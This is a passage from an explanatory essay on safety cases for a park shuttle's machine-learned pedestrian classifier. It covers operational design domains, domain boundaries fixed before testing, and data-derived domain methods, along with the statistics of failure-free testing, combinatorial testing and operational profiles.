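A few hard encounters can then dominate the result. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of frames in ordinary encounters but 60% in one encounter out of 500, in which a sign half hides the person. Overall it misses 5.1% of frames. A tester who treated all frames as independent would predict about one missed encounter in 3 million. Even if the frames are independent within each encounter, the true rate is

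$$0.998 \times 0.05^5 + 0.002 \times 0.6^5 \approx 0.00016$$

which is about 450 times the prediction and above the target. Nearly all of the misses come from the half-hidden people.

A requirement on sequences addresses clustering more directly than a limit on single frames. Borg and colleagues required that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the system should miss no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame. That would still be too weak for the shuttle, because the system could miss a pedestrian in all five frames of the remaining 1% of sequences, a rate one hundred times the shuttle's limit.

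Paterson and colleagues require their detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. For the model, they replace this requirement with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common measure combines missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the bounding boxes. Two detectors with the same score can miss different numbers of signs, so the developer must also show that a model with that score meets the original requirements, including the limit on missed signs.

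### Where the ODD enters the argument

In AMLAS, the York method, the developer builds the safety case for a learned component in six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a ready-made argument pattern for the developer to fill in, written in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram. Its linked boxes contain claims, strategies for breaking them into smaller claims, supporting evidence, context and assumptions.

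The top claim in AMLAS is that, in the defined environment, the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. The ODD is context for that claim. Paterson and colleagues stress that safety arguments hold only when their context holds. They also consider it particularly hard to describe an open environment completely, and suggest that developers may need a separate argument that the description is good enough.

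*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) instead treats the operating environment as an assumption. This assumption includes limits on the environment and the types and distribution of objects the system has to identify. A second assumption covers the technical system, such as the quality of sensor readings.

The choice of box is partly a matter of notation, but it also distinguishes definitions from factual statements. "Rain up to 10 mm/h" defines what the claim covers, so it works as context and cannot be false, whereas "Night rain makes up 5% of encounters" is a statement about the park that could be wrong. The average claim needs both, while the every-condition claim needs only the boundary. A developer who puts a whole ODD document into one context box can easily overlook that part of the argument depends on a forecast of the weather and the crowds.

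The two methods also support the top claim differently. AMLAS organises its argument by the stages of developing and deploying the component. The 2023 argument structure starts from the possible causes of failure, and its strategy is to show that developers have identified each weakness and either minimised it or mitigated its effects. Its five sub-claims cover the requirements, the data, the design, the measured performance and the response to problems during operation.

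In the safety argument Burton describes, developers measure the failure rate directly and also study particular weaknesses in the model, because testing the whole system can cover only a small part of the possible inputs. Where weaknesses remain, they can change the design or the training data, or add checks that run during operation. They still have to infer the actual failure rate from this evidence by induction, which Burton calls a "leap of faith" that developers should make as small as possible.

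For the shuttle, the analysis might trace the misses in night rain to a shortage of training images with wet reflections. The developer could collect more images, or compare the camera's results with radar. To cut the miss rate from 0.0015 to 0.0001 on its own, the radar check would have to catch 14 of every 15 misses. The claim would then cover the classifier and the radar check together. Burton warns that there may be no effective check during operation for some errors, including missed objects.

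### Redrawing the domain to fit

A sceptic could object that these distinctions matter little, because a developer can make almost any claim true by shrinking the ODD. If the shuttle's developer removes night rain from the ODD, the miss rate falls from 0.000094 to 0.00002 and the every-condition claim also becomes true, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

Safety engineers regard this as a legitimate measure. Burton lists redefining the operating context among the ways to improve a design. Borg and colleagues restricted their ODD to a rural single-lane road in clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. They chose these ideal conditions so that they could complete a safety case, and they warn that nobody should use the system in a real vehicle.

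A narrow claim like this is honest, because the reader can see how little it covers. It also limits the service, because a shuttle whose ODD excludes night rain must recognise when rain starts after dark, stop carrying passengers and leave them somewhere safe. A reader should therefore ask how much of the planned service lies inside the boundary, as well as how low the miss rate is there.

The objection is much more serious when the developer moves the boundary after a failure. Suppose the shuttle misses a woman in a long rain cape, and the developer replies that it never designed the classifier for capes. If it may do this every time, the domain becomes

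$$D' = \{\, i \in D : \text{the classifier recognises the person in } i \,\}$$

and the miss rate within $D'$ is zero for any classifier, even one that misses half the people in the park. The claim is then true by definition and useless to anyone deciding whether to let the shuttle run.

To rule this out, the developer must fix the boundary before collecting the results, and someone with the weather log, light readings and map, but not the classifier's output, must be able to sort every encounter as inside or outside it. "Rain of up to 10 mm/h at the vehicle, averaged over one minute" passes this test, but "adequate visibility for the classifier" does not. "Normal clothing" also fails unless the developer has defined it in writing beforehand. A domain derived from training data can pass if membership does not depend on whether the classifier was right.

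A developer can break the rule about timing without intending to deceive. For example, a classifier might miss one person in 5,000 in every condition, which is twice the permitted rate. Its developer tests it in 20,000 encounters, spread evenly over 100 conditions, and finds four misses, each in a different condition. The developer then removes those four conditions from the ODD as too difficult. The remaining 19,200 encounters contain no misses, but the true miss rate in the smaller domain is still one in 5,000, because the misses fell in those four conditions by chance. The developer needs fresh tests to support the new claim.

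*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes a related habit in the car industry, where developers often leave the safety argument until the end. An argument written that late tends to fit whatever evidence is available. The paper proposes that developers draft the argument in the concept phase and revise it together with the system.

The ODD can be revised while each claim keeps a fixed boundary, as long as each version of the ODD has its own claim. If the accident with the cape reveals a real weakness, the operator should restrict the service at once. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* recommends restricting or withdrawing a system in such cases until its developers can make an argument that accounts for the new knowledge. But the miss still counts against the old claim, because the shuttle was running under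 that claim when it happened.

### Who counts as a pedestrian

A developer can change the definition of a pedestrian as well as the boundary of the ODD. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a person on a mobility scooter, and the classifier misses a fifth of them. If these people count as pedestrians, they alone add 0.0002 to the average miss rate, which is twice the limit, but if they don't count, the classifier may pass. Borg and colleagues limited their requirement to people in upright poses, so it doesn't cover a person lying in the road, who needs automatic braking more than most people do.

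Even a careful developer cannot write a complete description of who counts as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki add that a training set cannot replace the missing specification, because it covers a finite number of cases and may not be representative. The lack of a complete specification conflicts with ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, which assumes that specifications are complete.

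Salay and Czarnecki assessed which verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 still apply when software lacks a specification or can't be interpreted, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the methods still apply, even if engineers can understand how the software works. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, nearly all of the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do.

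One proposal is to use partial specifications. For example, an upright figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian, and an object more than eight feet tall almost certainly is not. The classifier's answer should also stay the same if the person moves slightly to the right in the image, or if there is snow on the ground. Such rules are useful because each applies to an unlimited number of images, including ones that nobody has collected. But they leave out many people, such as someone in a wheelchair, and they rely on words like "arm" and "leg", which are as hard to specify in pixels as "pedestrian".

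The missing specification matters more for the no-error claim than for a miss rate. To prove the no-error claim, a developer would need to know the right answer for every possible image. To estimate a miss rate, the developer needs the right answer only for the encounters in the test, and people can usually agree on whether someone was there. Written rules for mobility scooters, children in pushchairs and other borderline cases, fixed before the test, would settle most of the rest. The missing specification still limits what the developer can conclude, because without it the developer can only hope that the classifier will treat an unfamiliar figure on the path as it treated the people in the test.

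Another option is to avoid the category. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* suggests a simpler requirement to detect every obstacle, human or not, much as the Capri pods did. Salay and Czarnecki would implement that requirement in a separate, conventionally programmed component and let the learned classifier improve the vehicle's behaviour within the limits it sets. The shuttle could then use its classifier to slow down earlier for people than for bushes, but it would again have to stop for an overhanging branch.

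## The written domain and the domain the classifier has learned

The shuttle's written ODD describes conditions such as rain, dusk and people on a path, but the classifier receives only numbers. A colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels is an array of about 2.8 million brightness values, and a pedestrian 20 metres away might account for less than half a percent of them. None of these values represents 10 mm/h of rain. Rain changes many of them slightly, but a lamp reflected in a wet slab, which changes a few of them a lot, may do more to cause a miss. The classifier's learned domain, meaning the conditions under which it works, therefore need not have the same limits as the written ODD.

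If the classifier works beyond the written limits, the operator loses some service the shuttle could have provided. If it fails inside them, the safety claim may be false.

### Ryan and McDermid's argument

Ryan and McDermid consider this mismatch serious enough to change how developers spend their effort. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety engineers describe the operating environment as people understand it, and this description shapes the training data, the tests and the limits on deployment.
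2. A learned component works on arrays of numbers and doesn't understand its context, so its actual operating domain is fundamentally different from the one people describe.
3. Tightening the description, testing more edge cases or adding training data may plug some holes, but it leaves the underlying mismatch in place.
4. Developers who rely too heavily on the human description will therefore miss safety problems and gain false confidence.

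Their example is a photograph in which YOLOv5, an object detector, labels street art on a building as a bus. A person can see that it is paint. A list of attributes such as fixed structures and illumination does not distinguish a painted wall from a bare one, so a written ODD that includes the wall also includes the painting.

One photograph shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are, and a shuttle that saw a phantom bus would stop unnecessarily rather than miss a person. Ryan and McDermid also give no figures for their claim that better descriptions and more data may achieve little for the effort involved. Even so, conditions that are hard for people, such as fog or rain, are not necessarily the ones that are hard for the classifier.

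They propose that developers "interrogate" the trained model to find its actual domain. Developers would still begin with a human description and design the model from it. They would then look for gaps between that description and the model's behaviour, and ask whether the rest of the system could compensate for each one. They would retrain only if a gap posed a severe enough risk and they had no better way to deal with it. Suppose the shuttle's developer finds that the classifier often misses people whose legs are hidden behind a planter. The shuttle has the planters on its map, so it could slow down near them, and the developer could leave the classifier unchanged.

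That example is easy because a person can name what the failures have in common. In other cases, the failures might share a pattern of pixel values that matches nothing a person would describe, leaving the developer with nothing to write down. Ryan and McDermid call this translation a substantial challenge and say they are unsure how feasible the whole approach is. Retraining makes it harder, since a new version of the model may have a substantially different domain, and the safety analysis would have to change with it. Ryan and McDermid also leave open whether a system could tolerate brief, or even fairly frequent, departures from its actual domain.

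An interrogated domain would also need new tests and a definition that doesn't depend on the classifier's output, as would any domain whose boundary was redrawn to fit results.

### Why somebody still has to write the domain down

An operator deciding at seven in the morning whether to start the service can check the forecast for rain, but nobody can check whether the day's images will fall inside some region of a space with 2.8 million dimensions. Similarly, people collecting training data can go to the park on wet nights, but they can't set out to collect arrays of a particular kind.

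Regulators also need a written boundary, because they have to know what the evidence is supposed to cover. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain", and a domain that exists only in a model's parameters has not been declared.

This reply shows that a written ODD is necessary, but not that it is enough. Ryan and McDermid accept the need for one, since their own procedure starts from a written ODD. The remaining dispute is over how much effort to put into each description, which depends on how far the learned domain departs from the written one in a given system.

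### A separate domain for the learned component

Aviation engineers narrow the gap by defining a separate domain for the learned component. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of an "AI/ML constituent", a bundle of hardware and software that contains at least one learned model and the processing steps around it. A description of the whole system is usually too coarse for choosing training data, so engineers use the constituent's ODD to guide how they select, collect and prepare the data, and later how they monitor data in operation. EASA considers a correct and complete ODD necessary for adequate data quality.

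EASA uses these terms differently from SAE, which applies "ODD" to the whole driving automation system. EASA would call the shuttle's table of conditions an operational domain, and the pedestrian classifier would also need a more detailed ODD.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sets out how to pass a domain down from one level to the next. It describes each domain by three groups of parameters: the environment, the operation of the aircraft, and the health of the system, such as whether a sensor has failed. Each parameter has a permitted range and, where relevant, a distribution showing how often its values occur.

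One example is an aircraft taking off. The aircraft's domain is its flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which it may fly. The learned component receives inputs only from the take-off part of this envelope, up to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The model inside the component covers only altitudes from sea level upwards, because there is too little data from lower runways. The component must therefore handle inputs from those runways without the model. Experience in service can also show that the written limits are wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so if the designers meant to include them, the upper limit should have been higher, perhaps Mach 0.5.

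The shuttle's developer could use the same scheme. The shuttle is allowed to run in up to 10 mm/h of rain by day or night, but if the training set contains few night images with more than 4 mm/h, the model's own ODD could be limited to 4 mm/h at night. In heavier rain at night, the software around the model would have to stop the shuttle or rely on another sensor.

Kaakai and colleagues also sort data by where it lies relative to the domain. An edge case lies on the boundary because one parameter has an extreme value, while a corner case can combine several extremes. Some corner cases can't occur, such as a stationary aircraft on a runway at 15,000 feet, because no runway is that high. An "inlier" is a record that an error has moved into the domain. For example, a scaling mistake might turn an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. Inliers are hard to detect because they look like ordinary data.

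The scheme ties the written domain to the data the model receives, but it works best when the domain is written in terms of the model's own inputs. The take-off model receives speed and altitude as numbers, so limits on speed and altitude are limits on its input. The pedestrian classifier receives pixels, which a limit of 4 mm/h constrains only indirectly, and this mismatch worries Ryan and McDermid.

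Aviation also lacks a settled way to show that such a domain is complete. Stefani (2026) notes that EASA requires a complete ODD, but ODDs are often just lists. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) sets out a process for specifying the constituent's ODD. For one collision-avoidance system, this process produced a more detailed ODD than earlier work had. EASA's guidance is still changing. Consultation on a third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, ran until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). The agency has also proposed detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act.

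### Building a domain from recorded conditions

Another approach is to derive the boundary from data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at the German Aerospace Center that treats each recorded operating condition as a point, with one coordinate for each parameter. A new condition counts as inside the domain if it is close enough to the recorded ones.

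The recorded points that define the domain are called anchor points. Around each anchor $x_i$ the method places a kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{w_{ik}^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ runs over the parameters, and $w_{ik}$ is the width of the kernel in that dimension. The method combines the $N$ kernels into a single score, the affinity:

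$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

The affinity $\alpha(x)$ has the same form as the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, so it stays between 0 and 1 however many anchors there are. A condition $x$ belongs to the domain if $\alpha(x) \ge \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a threshold. Several moderately close anchors can therefore place a condition inside the domain when none of them could do so alone.

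The kernel widths depend on how closely the records are spaced. For $N$ anchors, the widest kernels have a width of $\tilde d\sqrt{\ln N}$, where $\tilde d$ is the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour. With 1,000 anchors this is about 2.6 typical gaps, enough to bridge the space between neighbours. Isolated anchors get much narrower kernels. If an anchor's nearest neighbour is five typical gaps away in some dimension, its kernel there has about a twelfth of the maximum width, so one record of a freak storm adds very little to the domain. Before placing the kernels, the method merges records that the instruments cannot distinguish, so repeated records add nothing, even if a shuttle parked for an hour in drizzle logs the same condition thousands of times.

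To set the threshold, the developer holds back some records and decides the largest share of valid conditions the domain may wrongly exclude. With 99 held-back records and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity among them. A future record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 held-back records, and a limit of one in 10,000 needs at least 9,999.

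This guarantee limits how often the method rejects a valid condition, but not how often it accepts an invalid one, so it protects the service rather than the pedestrians. To exclude invalid conditions, the developer can supply records labelled as outside the domain. The method then finds the labelled point with the highest affinity and shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it, repeating this until every labelled point has an affinity below a chosen limit. Christensen and colleagues prove that this process always ends, but it guarantees exclusion only at the labelled points.

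### An example with rain and light

Suppose the shuttle's log contains four conditions: no rain at 10 lux, 2 mm/h at 10 lux, 2 mm/h at 10,000 lux and 8 mm/h at 10,000 lux. The first two come from a lit path at night and the others from daytime. To make the parameters comparable, we divide rainfall by 10 mm/h and scale the logarithm of the light level so that 1 lux becomes 0 and 10,000 lux becomes 1. Four records are too few to set the kernel widths from their spacing, so we assume a width of 0.1 for every kernel and a threshold of 0.8.

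At 1 mm/h and 10 lux, the new condition lies midway between the two night records, at a distance of 0.1 from each. Each kernel contributes $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, which is below the threshold. Together they give

$$1 - (1 - 0.61)^2 \approx 0.85$$

so light rain at night is inside the domain. The table compares this result and two others with simpler ways of drawing a boundary. One gives each parameter its own range, like a checklist. The other is the convex hull, the shape that an elastic band would form if someone stretched it around the recorded points.

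| Condition | Within the separate ranges | Within the convex hull | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm/h at 10 lux | Yes | Yes | 0.85 |
| 4 mm/h at 300 lux | Yes | Yes | 0.0002 |
| 8 mm/h at 10 lux | Yes | No | Almost 0 |

Heavy rain at night passes the checklist because the log contains both heavy rain and night, though never together. The convex hull excludes this combination but includes moderate rain at dusk, which is also missing from the log, while the kernels exclude both.

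The result still depends on the scale chosen for each parameter. At 2 mm/h and 300 lux, the affinity is about 0.002 on the logarithmic scale. On a linear scale from 0 to 10,000 lux, 300 lux is very close to 10 lux, and the affinity rises to about 0.96, so light rain at dusk moves from outside the domain to inside. Christensen and colleagues show that, with suitable normalisation, a change of units makes no difference, but switching from a linear to a logarithmic scale is more than a change of units. The kernel method therefore depends on a person's judgement of whether dusk resembles night closely enough for the camera.

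### How well the method recovers a known domain

To test the method, Christensen and colleagues used artificial domains with known boundaries. They measured agreement by dividing the area that two regions share by the total area they cover, so that 1 means a perfect match. With 1,000 anchors and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the kernel method did much better than the convex hull on irregular shapes:

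| Shape of the true domain | Kernel method | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate discs | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The hull matches the ring slightly better overall than the kernel method does, but it fills in the hole, while the kernel method's errors lie mostly in a thin layer along the boundary. In a five-dimensional test with the fixed threshold, the kernel method accepted 86% of the points outside the true domain. Thresholds set from held-back records excluded at least 93.6% of outside points in further tests on three domains, including the five-dimensional one.

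Established statistical methods can also draw a region around data, and several ranked points slightly more accurately than the kernels on the two-dimensional shapes. Christensen and colleagues argue that a safety case benefits from a procedure that gives the same boundary whatever the order of the records. They don't claim that the kernels are more accurate.

They then applied the method to two neural-network systems that help aircraft avoid collisions, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. The vertical system had 622,110 anchor points and the horizontal system 385,925. Each test used a million sample conditions, half of them spread across and slightly beyond the permitted ranges and half close to recorded states. The known domain contained 79% of the vertical samples and 74% of the horizontal ones, but more than 99% of the samples that the method accepted.

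The method also rejected many valid conditions. With the threshold set for a 10% budget, it accepted 59% of the valid samples for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The budget applies to future records from the same source, and the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted ranges. More records of the same kind would hardly have helped. At the lowest threshold, 5,000 anchors recovered about 63% of the valid samples for the vertical system, the same share as all 622,110 anchors.

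In another test, the vertical system's domain excluded a dangerous region where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in that region. The kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after the researchers labelled points from the region as outside the domain.

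These results are encouraging, but the case is favourable because the recorded parameters, such as relative altitude and time to closest approach, are the same quantities the collision-avoidance networks use to choose a manoeuvre. For the shuttle, the kernels would describe rainfall and light, while the classifier would work on pixels.

The method also doesn't use the classifier's output. It finds where the records are dense, and a classifier can fail in a condition that is common in its training set. Suppose the shuttle's log contains thousands of encounters in night rain, where the classifier misses people at 15 times the permitted rate. Night rain would still have an affinity close to 1. Christensen and colleagues state that unsafe conditions remain inside the domain if they appear in the data, and they present the result as one piece of evidence to support expert-written ODDs, not replace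 them. A developer could combine the method with Ryan and McDermid's proposal by labelling conditions in which the classifier performs badly as outside the domain.

### Dimensions that nobody recorded

The affinity depends only on the parameters in the log. If the shuttle records rainfall and light but not the glare of lamps on wet paving, two encounters with the same rainfall and light have the same affinity, even if glare hides the pedestrian in one of them. Collecting more records of the same parameters doesn't help, because they don't include glare either.

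Something similar happened in the vertical collision-avoidance test, where the other aircraft was flying level in every record, so its vertical speed was always zero. A kernel needs a parameter that varies, so Christensen and colleagues left vertical speed out. The resulting affinity cannot distinguish a level aircraft from one climbing at 2,000 feet per minute. In this case the engineers knew about the parameter and could add a separate rule for it.

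Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that lies inside an ODD only because somebody left out a parameter. In their take-off example, the ODD includes speed and altitude but not air temperature. Warmer air lowers the Mach number at the same true airspeed, so the model can receive an ordinary-looking input and give a response suited to different conditions. They warn that monitoring in operation may not detect such data, since engineers who could detect it would already have included the relevant parameter. A range check can sometimes detect the problem because the model's output falls outside its permitted range, but it would not work for the pedestrian classifier, whose score is always between 0 and 1.

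Their main remedy is to search more thoroughly for parameters during development, although each added parameter leaves fewer records for each combination of conditions.

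## What testing can show within the domain

Even if the shuttle's developer has named every condition that matters, it still has to show that the classifier misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters under those conditions. The most direct evidence is a long test without a miss. Two months of service may be enough if the limit applies to the average miss rate across those conditions, but testing every combination of conditions separately could take centuries.

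### A run of encounters without a miss

Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier misses the person in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the probability of no misses in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. A clean test is evidence against any value of $p$ that would have made such a result unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the largest value that the test fails to rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

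The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. For the shuttle's limit of 0.0001, the exact calculation is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.0001)} \approx 29{,}955.8$$

The developer therefore needs 29,956 encounters without a miss, or about 60 days at 500 encounters a day.

The resulting 95% confidence means that if the miss rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a miss. It does not mean that the classifier has a 95% probability of meeting its target, because that probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

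A classifier can fail this test even if its miss rate is well below the limit. At half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 encounters without a miss. For a 90% chance, its miss rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the limit. The developer could instead plan a longer test, with about 47,400 encounters to allow one miss or about 63,000 to allow two, but must choose the number of allowed misses in advance. Extending the test after each miss would give a bad classifier extra chances to pass.

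The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every miss. Most of the shuttle's misses would not injure anyone, so a reviewer or another sensor has to find them. If reviewers noticed only half of the misses, the developer would need twice as many encounters.

Dong and colleagues model a classifier's failures as a series of independent trials. This is a strong assumption in a park, where some people visit regularly. If the test consisted of about 3,000 people seen ten times each, and the classifier either always recognised a given person or always missed them, the test would provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent encounters. The upper bound on the miss rate would then be one in 1,000, ten times the limit.

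### Counting the combinations

The test above supports a claim about the average. If the limit applies in every named condition, the developer needs to test each one. A simplified version of the shuttle's domain, with particulates included because its text doesn't exclude them, has these states:

| Attribute | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, light, moderate, heavy (up to 10 mm/h) | 4 |
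| Snowfall | None, light, moderate | 3 |
| Illumination | Day, low ambient light, night | 3 |
| Cloud | Clear, partly cloudy, overcast | 3 |
| Path surface | Dry, wet, snow, standing water, mirage | 5 |
| Particulates | None, fog, smoke, dust, volcanic ash, marine particles | 6 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 3,240 combinations. The developer would need 29,956 encounters for each combination, or about 97 million in total, which would take one shuttle about 530 years.

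Even a classifier whose miss rate was a tenth of the limit in every combination would fail that test. It would miss about 970 people and fail in about 840 of the combinations. A test that allowed for those misses would have to be even longer.

The count is crude because some combinations can't occur, such as a mirage on a snowy night, and marine particles are unlikely in east London. The table also treats the states of each attribute as exclusive, although smoke and fog can occur together and a path can be dry in one place and wet in another. It leaves out wind, crowds and clothing. If the developer excluded all particulates from the domain, 540 combinations would remain, and testing them would still take 89 years. Five years of service would provide enough encounters to test about 30 combinations.

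### Sampling conditions as often as they occur

To support the average claim, the developer needs only 29,956 encounters in total, drawn according to the operational profile. A trial service in the park draws them this way without any special design, because conditions appear in the trial about as often as they occur in the park. Relying on the trial adds the assumption that later use will have the same mix of conditions.

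A dry season can break that assumption. The classifier in the earlier example misses 0.0015 of pedestrians in night rain and 0.00002 elsewhere. Suppose night rain accounts for 1% of encounters during the trial but 10% during the following winter:

| | Trial | Winter service |
|---|---|---|
| Share of night rain | 1% | 10% |
| Average miss rate | 0.000035 | 0.000168 |
| Chance of no miss in 29,956 encounters | 35% | 0.7% |

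The classifier exceeds its limit in winter, yet it has about a one-in-three chance of passing the trial. A longer trial in the same dry weather would not help, because the classifier meets the limit under the trial's mix of conditions.

The developer can allow for some change in the profile. If no condition becomes more than three times as common as it was in the test, the average miss rate can at most triple. The developer can therefore cover every such change by showing that the miss rate under the test profile is at most one-third of the limit, which takes about 90,000 encounters without a miss. This margin does not cover a condition that never appeared in the test, because any frequency above zero is more than three times its frequency in the test.

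The developer could also test a few broad conditions separately. With 29,956 failure-free encounters in night rain and as many in all other conditions, the developer could support the limit for any mixture of the two. But at the original 5% share, only 25 encounters a day occur in night rain, so collecting enough of them would take more than three years. The mix of encounters within night rain could still change, for example if more people started carrying umbrellas.

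A profile has to describe how conditions occur together. If 30% of encounters happen at night and 10% in rain, encounters in rain at night could make up anywhere from 0% to 10% of the total. At a miss rate of 0.0015, they would add between 0 and 0.00015 to the average, and the upper figure alone exceeds the limit for the whole average. Multiplying the two shares gives 3%, but this is correct only if people are equally willing to walk in the rain by day and by night.

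Carmakers face the same problem with traffic. ISO 21448, their standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann argue in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) that the data must come from customers' own vehicles, because isolated roadside observation cannot be representative enough. They propose splitting each recorded drive into actions, such as braking or changing lane, and fitting a curve to each one. The vehicle would send these compact descriptions wirelessly, and analysts would work out how often different combinations occur. They say that how to represent the distributions and correlations is still an open research question.

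### Testing pairs and triples

Pairwise testing reduces the number of combinations to test by requiring only that each pair of states appear together in at least one test. One test on a wet, foggy, overcast night covers wet with fog, wet with night, fog with overcast, and several other pairs. The shuttle needs at least 30 tests, because its five path surfaces and six particulate states alone form 30 pairs. Covering every triple takes at least 120 tests.

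Pairwise testing relies on the assumption that any serious weakness depends on at most two attributes, and testing triples raises that limit to three. A classifier that fails only when lamplight, a wet path and a dark coat occur together could pass every pairwise test.

Pairwise coverage also doesn't determine how many times to repeat each test. One encounter per combination reliably finds only failures that happen nearly every time. If the miss rate in a condition is 0.0015, the developer needs about 2,000 encounters in that condition for a 95% chance of seeing even one miss. Showing that the shuttle meets its limit in each of 30 combinations would take about 900,000 encounters, or five years, and the developer would still have to assume that it performs similarly in the other 3,210.

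In the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, Borg and colleagues applied pairwise testing to the pedestrian's appearance, position, distance, speed and direction, and to the car's speed. They used a software tool to reduce the 2,430 possible combinations to 25 scenarios. These scenarios cannot cover every pair of values, although Borg and colleagues describe the pairwise coverage as complete. Six appearances and five directions form 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them. The published list covers 21 of the 30 and omits, for instance, a child walking straight towards the car.

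### Simulation and the gaps between tested conditions

A simulator can produce fog or a wet night on demand, and computing time may not be the main obstacle to testing. SMIRK took a median of 22 milliseconds to process an image. At five images per encounter, one computer could process 97 million encounters in about four months, plus the time to generate the images.

The developer then has to assume that the classifier misses simulated people about as often as real ones. This is hard to check directly when misses are rare. A shuttle that only just met its target would miss a real person about once in 20 days, so a useful comparison of miss rates would need much of the road testing that the simulator was meant to replace. Errors on single frames are more common, so the developer could compare those instead, but would then have to argue that similar errors on frames imply similar errors on encounters.

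Simulators are also good for finding failures. A search program can vary the pedestrian's speed and direction, moving towards settings that nearly cause a collision. Borg and colleagues used a fixed grid of settings for their evidence but recommend such searches for locating weaknesses. Because a search favours settings likely to cause failures, the share of failures it finds is not an estimate of the failure rate in use. Dong and colleagues likewise distinguish testing to find faults from testing to assess reliability.

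Developers can also leave gaps between tested conditions if they have reason to think that performance changes gradually. Suppose the miss rate at night is 0.00005 both in light rain of 1 mm/h and in heavy rain of 9 mm/h. If it can change by at most 0.00001 for each extra mm/h, it can't exceed 0.00009 anywhere between them:

$$r(x) \le r(x_0) + L\,|x - x_0|$$

Here $x_0$ is the nearest tested rainfall rate and $L$ is the greatest possible change in the miss rate per mm/h. The argument depends on $L$, which two tests cannot establish. The argument is also unreliable near a sudden physical change. For example, a path starts to reflect lamps once a thin film of water covers it, so going from dry to barely wet may change the miss rate more than going from 1 to 9 mm/h.

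### Combining local robustness with the operational profile

The method of Dong and colleagues combines a local form of this argument with the operational profile. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and estimates the overall probability of misclassification, $\lambda$, as

$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the error rate within that cell. The formula resembles the average claim, but the cells are regions of pixel values, so nobody has to name them. The calculation has four steps:

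1. Choose the cell size. In the image collections that earlier researchers examined, images with different correct labels were always at least a certain distance apart. Cells smaller than that distance should each have only one correct label.
2. Estimate the profile by placing a bell-shaped kernel on each recorded input and adding the kernels together.
3. Generate random inputs inside each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
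4. Multiply each error rate by the cell's probability, add the results, and calculate an upper confidence bound.

Dong and colleagues show this with points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. If every cell were equally likely, the error rate would be 0.30%. Under the estimated operational profile it is 0.49%, because the classifier makes most of its errors near the middle of the square, where inputs are most common. A developer who spread the tests evenly would understate the error rate by almost two-fifths.

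The same classifier got 1.8% of an ordinary test set wrong, nearly four times the method's estimate. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the classifier is robust to small changes. But if the test points represent operational use, as the method assumes of its data, their error rate is a direct estimate of the same quantity. One possible cause of the gap is how the method treats cells that contain no data. It decides the correct label for each of these cells by a vote among the classifier's own answers. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote gives the wrong label and the method counts the cell as free of errors.

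Images have far too many dimensions for a complete grid, so Dong and colleagues used a second neural network to compress each camera image from a simulated underwater vehicle into eight numbers. They estimated the profile from these numbers, reconstructed images from them, and tested small changes around a random sample. To find very rare errors, they used a technique that breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. For example, an error rate of one in a million becomes six successive probabilities of one in ten.

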